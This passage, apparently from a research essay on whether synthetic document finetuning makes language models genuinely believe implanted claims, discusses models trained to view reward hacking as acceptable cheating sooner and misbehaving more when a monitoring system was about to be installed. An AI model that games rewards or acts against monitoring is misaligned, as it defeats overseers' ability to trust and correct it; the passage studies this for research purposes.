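Some failures are compatible with belief. A model that gives up 450°F after a search returns several reliable recipes that disagree is doing what a reasonable person would do. Being able to produce the old answer is also only weak evidence against belief. People who have changed their minds remember what they used to think, and an SDF model that mentions 350°F as common advice before recommending 450°F may be doing something similar. The evidence against belief is stronger if the model relies on the old answer when it has no new information and nobody has suggested that anything is wrong.

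In later training, the models that Jose and Stastny had trained to see reward hacking as acceptable learned to cheat sooner than the original model, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. That could reflect approval, but the training documents also described the tricks, which could explain the speed. Two other results fit less well with a changed belief. Before any of these models had learned to cheat, they misbehaved more often in a scenario where a company was about to install a system for monitoring them. And a prompt that normally stops cheating from spreading into wider misconduct worked unreliably on them, although it repeated what the documents had taught. If the models had fully accepted that teaching, the prompt should have worked at least as well as before.

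This result is stronger evidence that the belief doesn't guide what the models learn than that they don't accept it at all. A person can accept that a spider is harmless and still flinch. The experiment also tested only one model in one kind of training environment, on a subject that pre-training may have linked unusually closely to bad behaviour.

A cleaner test would make the model's success depend on the truth without hinting that its knowledge is wrong. For example, researchers could ask the model trained on the cubic law of gravity to plan a spacecraft's orbit, and tell it that a physics simulator will score the plan. A model that accepts the cubic law would expect the simulator to use it too and have no reason to drop it, while a model that is only playing along would have a reason to return to the square law. The researchers should give the same task to a model with the claim in its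 prompt and to one told to pretend, and use the Jacobian lens to check for words like "false" while each model works. If the trained model plans with the cubic law and fails, that would be better evidence of belief than confident answers. If it uses the square law without saying so, its earlier answers did not reflect the law it relies on.
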